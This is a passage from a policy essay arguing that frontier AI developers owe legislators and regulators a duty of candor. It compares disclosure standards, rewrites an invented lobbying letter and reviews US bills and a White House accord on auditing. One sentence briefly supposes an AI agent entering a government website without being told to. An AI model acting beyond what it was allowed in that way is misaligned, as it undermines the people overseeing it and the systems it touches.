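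Heath goes further on lobbying, arguing that companies should not oppose rules meant to correct a market failure such as pollution, where a company harms people outside the transaction. His examples are the oil industry's fight against the ban on leaded gasoline and American carmakers' lobbying against mandatory seat belts. In his view, these companies acted wrongly twice, first by exploiting the failure and then by spending money to preserve it. *Markets, Games, and Lobbying* extends his theory and concludes that lobbying in general is impermissible, though sometimes excusable, because it routinely produces market failures and is often meant to.

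That conclusion seems too strong. A legislature trying to correct a market failure may still write a bad bill, and the companies it regulates may be well placed to notice, as they were with SB 1047's early testing standard. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* raises a related objection, that when companies harm society by seeking favors from the state, this is a government failure, not a market failure. If so, a theory of fair competition between companies may give too little guidance on how they should treat officials.

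A duty of candor is easier to defend than Heath's principle because it lets companies oppose any bill they like. Heath's principle would require OpenAI to decide whether SB 1047 corrected a market failure before writing to Senator Wiener, while a duty of candor would require it only to support its forecasts honestly and not to hide relevant facts about its own models. Heath also warns that a company that behaves well may lose to a competitor that doesn't, and he thinks this pressure can excuse misconduct without justifying it. A developer that voluntarily discloses its failed tests may face tougher rules than a rival that keeps quiet, which is a reason to apply the same duty to every frontier developer.

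### Does the public deserve as much?

It can seem odd for developers to owe officials more candor than they owe the public those officials serve. The public bears the risk, chooses the legislators, and has fewer ways to check a company's claims than officials, who have staff and sometimes subpoena power. If the duty comes from dependence on developers, they would owe the public more, because the public depends on them more.

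This objection is right about misleading statements. A half-truth about safety tests is no better in a blog post than in a letter to a committee, and SB 53 sensibly bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk regardless of audience. If the standard for public statements were looser, developers could also exploit it to mislead officials, who read the news.

Statements to officials differ from public statements in what a company should volunteer. Some facts would help both an official and an attacker, such as the details about biological weapons that Amodei left out of his Senate testimony. Disclosing them in a confidential briefing is less risky, so a company has less excuse for silence there than in public. Officials can also do more with the facts, since they can order a fix, delay a release or write a rule, while the public can do little until the next election.

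A company might give officials an alarming test result in private, then use confidentiality as an excuse to withhold it from customers while continuing to reassure them. A company's heightened duty to officials therefore shouldn't reduce what it owes the public, and most of what it tells officials about the safety of its products should become public once it is safe to publish.

### The speaker or the channel?

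Another rival view is that the duty should depend on the setting in which a statement is made rather than on who makes it. Anyone who testifies under oath, applies for a license or meets a regulator without other parties present would owe the same candor, whether they came from OpenAI, a university or a safety group. The stricter rules in other fields mostly work this way. For example, a lawyer must volunteer unfavorable facts when the other side is absent, whoever the client is.

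The view has three advantages. It applies equally to companies and critics, which answers the complaint that a special duty would favor the developers' opponents. It covers trade associations without an argument about whom they represent. It also explains why private meetings are more worrying than hearings.

But a rule based only on the channel would be easy to avoid, since a company that had to volunteer its failed tests in meetings but not in letters could send letters instead. The rule would also require too little of some speakers and too much of others. An academic and a developer's head of safety might attend the same meeting, but only the head of safety would know about the developer's unpublished results, so it would make little sense to hold both equally responsible for omitting them.

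The two views are compatible if the speaker's knowledge determines which facts they must disclose, and the channel determines how much they must do without being asked.

| | Informed opponents can answer | Nobody else can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that anyone can check, such as a bill's text | Ordinary duty not to deceive | Describe them fairly, including the main points against |
| Facts that only the speaker has, such as unpublished test results | Volunteer those that would change the official's view | The same, with more care, since no one will catch an omission |

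The bottom row applies to anyone with exclusive knowledge. If a safety group's own tests showed that a model was less dangerous than the group had told a committee, the group would have a duty to give the committee those results. In practice, the row will apply to developers far more often than to anyone else, because they train the models.

A developer that helped write a trade association's letter can be blamed for leaving out its own test results, but the association usually cannot be, because it has no access to them. If the developer knows that the letter will leave officials with a false belief about its models, it should correct the letter or tell the officials the truth itself.

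## What a duty of candor would require in practice

A company that accepts a duty of candor still has to decide what to include in its letters to legislators and regulators. It could follow one of four standards, each of which includes the duties in the rows above it.

| Standard | What the witness or letter writer must do | What it would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false statements | Check that each sentence is true | The founders' claim that SB 1047 would jail developers for failing to foresee misuse | Very little |
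| No half-truths | Add any fact that a true sentence needs to keep it from misleading | Altman's "I have no equity in OpenAI" | Time, and a reason to say less |
| Contrary evidence | Give the known evidence against each point they raise | A letter that praises the firm's safety team and omits failed tests | Asking around inside the firm, and handing opponents material |
| Everything material | Volunteer any fact that could affect the decision, whether or not they have raised the subject | Silence about the Medicare breach while ministers weighed a deal with OpenAI | Enormous letters, and guesswork about what the official needs |

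A ban on half-truths would allow a developer to say "We employ a large safety team," since the sentence is complete as it stands. Under the contrary-evidence standard, if one of the developer's models had failed five of its ten tests, the developer would also have to disclose that, because the statement brings up the safety of its models.

"Known" means the same here as in the test for selective emphasis, so it includes what the responsible team would have told the writers if asked. For a letter about safety testing, the writers would have to talk to the head of testing and write down what she said.

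A duty to disclose everything material would force a company to guess which facts a legislator needed, and its lawyers would probably send everything, as patent applicants do with examiners. Its one advantage is that it would cover breaches the company had never mentioned, but a separate rule requiring companies to report breaches within days would do that better, because they would know what to report and to whom.

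The contrary-evidence standard therefore seems best for facts that only a developer has. A ban on half-truths is probably enough for arguments about a bill's text, which opponents can check.

### One letter, rewritten

Suppose a state bill would require outside experts to test every new frontier model before release. An invented developer writes to the committee to oppose the bill as drafted, and its letter includes these sentences:

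1. "Outside testing could delay our next model by as much as six months and cost the state research jobs."
2. "We already employ 120 people who test every model for dangerous capabilities before release."
3. "Technology employers across the state share our concerns."

All three are literally true. But the company's release team estimated a delay of two to six months, most likely three, and nobody there has studied the effect on jobs. In April an outside contractor took two days to get advice on biological weapons out of a model that the company's testers had passed. The employers in the last sentence belong to a trade association that the company helps fund.

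A ban on false statements would leave the letter as it is. A ban on half-truths would change the sentence about delay, which gives the longest estimate without the likeliest one, and probably the sentence about other employers. It would not touch the one about the 120 testers. Under the contrary-evidence standard, the company would write something like this:

1. "Our release team expects outside testing to delay our next model by two to six months, most likely three, because an outside test of our last model took 11 weeks. We have not studied the effect on jobs."
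2. "We employ 120 people who test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. In April, however, an outside contractor took two days to find a way of getting advice on biological weapons that our testers had missed. We have fixed the fault and can brief you on it in private."
3. "Each month of delay would cost us about $40 million in sales. The State Technology Alliance, to which we gave $600,000 this year, opposes the bill outright. We do not: we would support it if the law required testers to finish within 90 days."

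The new version is about three times as long. It also hurts the company, because the bill's sponsor will certainly quote the contractor's finding, which is a good argument for outside testing. But the company keeps its argument about delay and makes it more useful, because a staff member can use "most likely three" months and "90 days" to draft an amendment, while she can do little with "as much as six months".

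### Secrets, dissent and unfinished investigations

A company can usually protect a trade secret by describing a finding without the method behind it. The committee needs to know that the contractor succeeded in two days, but it doesn't need the prompts. If the company must leave out something important, it should say so and explain why, so the reader knows to ask.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, takes this approach to published safety reports. The version that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would let developers redact trade secrets, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the unredacted text to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. No such arrangement exists for a letter to a California legislator, which is a public record, so a private briefing is the nearest substitute.

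Information that attackers could use belongs in closed session. A witness who says only "I can't discuss that here" may still mislead, because senators could take this for a routine precaution. The witness could instead say, "The results worried us, and I would like to give you the details in closed session," so that senators know there is something to hear. If even that statement would help an attacker, the company should brief the committee before the hearing. Companies could also cite security to hide something merely embarrassing, so some official should always receive the full version.

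When staff disagreement is serious enough to report, a sentence such as "Our testing team thought the tests too short to support this conclusion, and management disagreed" would be enough. The letter need not name the dissenters, because doing so would mainly discourage their colleagues from speaking up. The company could also ask the head of the relevant team to read each draft and record whether she agrees with it.

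During an investigation, a company can give partial information and a date for the next update, which is roughly what OpenAI's Jason Kwon promised in Sydney. It is harder to say when the duty begins. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident had occurred, and would let them amend the report later. That threshold seems about right, since a company could not wait for certainty but would not have to report every odd log entry.

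### Means of enforcement

Oaths do little to enforce the stricter standards because perjury covers only false statements. Written follow-up questions take little effort and can be more effective if they are precise. A company can answer "Are your models safe?" selectively. A committee would learn more by asking how many tests the company ran to see whether its model would help with biological weapons, how many of them the model failed, and whether anyone responsible for the tests disagrees with the company's conclusion. A company would find it hard to give misleading answers to these questions without lying or visibly dodging. The committee should publish the answers, and any refusals to answer, before it votes.

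Officials could also post a short note after each private meeting, saying who attended, what the attendees asked for and what facts they offered. If the European Commission had done this in 2022, OpenAI's critics could have answered the company's points before the European Parliament voted. Some officials will resist because the notes would also show whom they listen to.

Committees can establish what a company knew by demanding documents. In December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's Jensen Huang on whether he had "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to a firm called Megaspeed, as he had told Bloomberg. Warren said afterwards that he had "demonstrably lied to Congress", according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Nvidia's shipping and inspection records would do more to settle that accusation than another round of questions. Subpoenas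 for the company's board looked likely. But committees tend to demand documents only after a scandal, when they may already have acted on the misleading statement.

An employee can speak up earlier. In the invented case, someone on the testing team could tell the committee about the contractor's finding before it votes. A federal draft from June 2026 included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version lists no such protections, which is a serious gap. SB 53's whistleblower clause leaves out policy staff who report a misleading letter, and any protection should also cover them.

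Penalties need to grow the longer a company conceals an incident. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the July FRONTIER text would count each day as a separate violation. If a company took as long to report to the Under Secretary as OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, it would miss a 72-hour deadline by 26 days and could owe $26 million. That is less than OpenAI was spending every eight weeks to search its records for incidents, but it would still be a much stronger incentive to report promptly than a single $1 million fine.

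The breach would also have to count as a critical safety incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 includes loss of control over a model only if it causes injury or major property damage. The July FRONTIER text includes any "loss of control" but does not define the term, so a developer could dispute whether an agent that entered a government website without being told to was out of control.

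An outside auditor could check the hypothetical letter in an afternoon by asking for the release team's estimate and the contractor's report. The auditor's instructions would have to cover the company's statements to officials, which audits of safety procedures normally would not examine.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By January 31 they are to have minimum standards for those controls,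 and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, without officials learning anything new. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had told the Senate that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that audits should be mandatory. Their description of voluntary commitments is hard to dispute in the accord's case, though an auditor with good access could still find a lot.

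| Measure | Who examines the developer | How it could help officials check statements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Auditors' findings, if officials see them | Voluntary, with no date for results |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Regular reports to the Commerce Department, and full records on request | Bans false impressions only in one kind of report |
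| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Officials can withhold approval of a model | The same power could punish a candid company |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Officials run their own tests | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most to let officials check developers' safety claims. Evaluators would test models before the company used them internally or released them, so the government would no longer depend on the company's account of its own results. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican backer, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The 18-month delay is a problem because officials would spend that time relying mostly on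 what companies chose to tell them.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on outsiders whom the developers pay, but the July text has sensible safeguards. Compliance auditors could see records and interview staff, and developers could not tie the auditors' pay to their findings. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit a report before officials saw it. If the verifier found that a statement in the developer's formal response to the government about an earlier report was no longer accurate, the verifier would have seven days to say so. This comes close to a duty to correct, though the verifier would be responsible for the correction.

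The bill is much weaker on lobbying. Developers could not knowingly "convey a false impression" in the transparency reports they publish with new models. That rule would cover selective emphasis, but a developer could give a senator the same false impression in a letter without breaking it. Starting in 2028, Congress would receive only a yearly incident summary that did not identify the companies. Published audit reports would help a senator more, depending on how much the developer had redacted.

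The July text would also have overridden overlapping state laws, and Trahan's office named California's SB 53 as one of its targets. The wording of SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers letters and testimony, so Congress might have replaced it with a narrower ban. The revised FRONTIER Act does not override stronger state laws, and neither do the other two bills, according to Hashim and colleagues.

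In September, Senator Adam Schiff praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). On December 3 he introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. American developers would then be applicants, like companies that want to build nuclear reactors, and it would be much easier to demand strict candor from them, at least about the model under review.

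Even with a perfect audit of a developer's model, officials would still have to use written questions and document demands to find out whether the developer plans to leave California, how much its chief executive has invested in suppliers, or which trade association it is paying to oppose a bill.

### The incentive to say less

One objection to SB 53's ban on misleading statements is that cautious lawyers will tell executives to stop discussing catastrophic risk, because a company can never break the ban by staying silent. A company can skip interviews and blog posts, though not safety reports.

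In the ten-test example, suppose a firm whose model passed five tests and failed five would have mentioned only the passes. If the ban leads that firm to say nothing, a trusting legislator's confidence in the model stays at 50% instead of rising to 95%, which is closer to the less than 1% that the full results support. But if the ban also silences a firm that ran only five tests, all of which its model passed, her confidence in that model stays at 50% when it should be 95%. Her accuracy improves by 45 points in the first case and falls by the same amount in the second, so on these numbers the ban helps only if it silences more misleading firms than honest ones.

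Firms with alarming news could also decide to say nothing, and that may be worse. Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons was a forecast that could easily have been wrong. SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, so a similar warning that states its basis should be safe, though a cautious lawyer might still advise against it.

There is weak evidence that the ban has not had this effect. In September 2026, more than eight months after the ban took effect, Schiff wrote that AI experts and industry executives were "delivering a clear message" about serious risks. Nobody knows what they would have said without the law, and most of the year's incidents were too public to ignore.

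The better answer to the objection is to require companies to disclose specific facts, so that they cannot stay silent about the most important ones. SB 53 does this only partly because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, lawmakers dropped the disclosure of testing details that SB 1047 would have required. Honest firms would have little to fear from a short list of required facts, such as which dangerous capabilities a company tested for and how many tests the model failed. The list would also make the ban on misleading statements much harder to avoid.

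### When officials punish bad news

A company may also keep quiet because it fears the officials themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a journalist's summary, but a company that took it as accurate would hesitate to send the White House an auditor's discouraging report.

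The risk grows with officials' power over releases. If the government must approve each model, it can reject one because its developer testified for a bill the administration disliked, and claim the reason was safety. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, so some of this leverage may already exist.

The July FRONTIER text shows how a law could limit the danger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A rule against misleading officials needs similar limits. A court should decide whether a company broke the rule, because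 a senator embarrassed by the testimony is a poor judge of whether it was misleading. Penalties should apply to misleading statements of fact about the company and its models, and to predictions only if the company misstated their basis.

Officials also need to be able to act on what they learn. If a developer admits that its model helps people make biological weapons, the government may have good reason to delay the release, and the developer may regard the delay as punishment. A promise never to use a disclosure against the company that made it would keep officials from acting in such cases. It would be more sensible to reduce the penalty for the underlying violation when a company reports it promptly and to increase the penalty when the company hides it.
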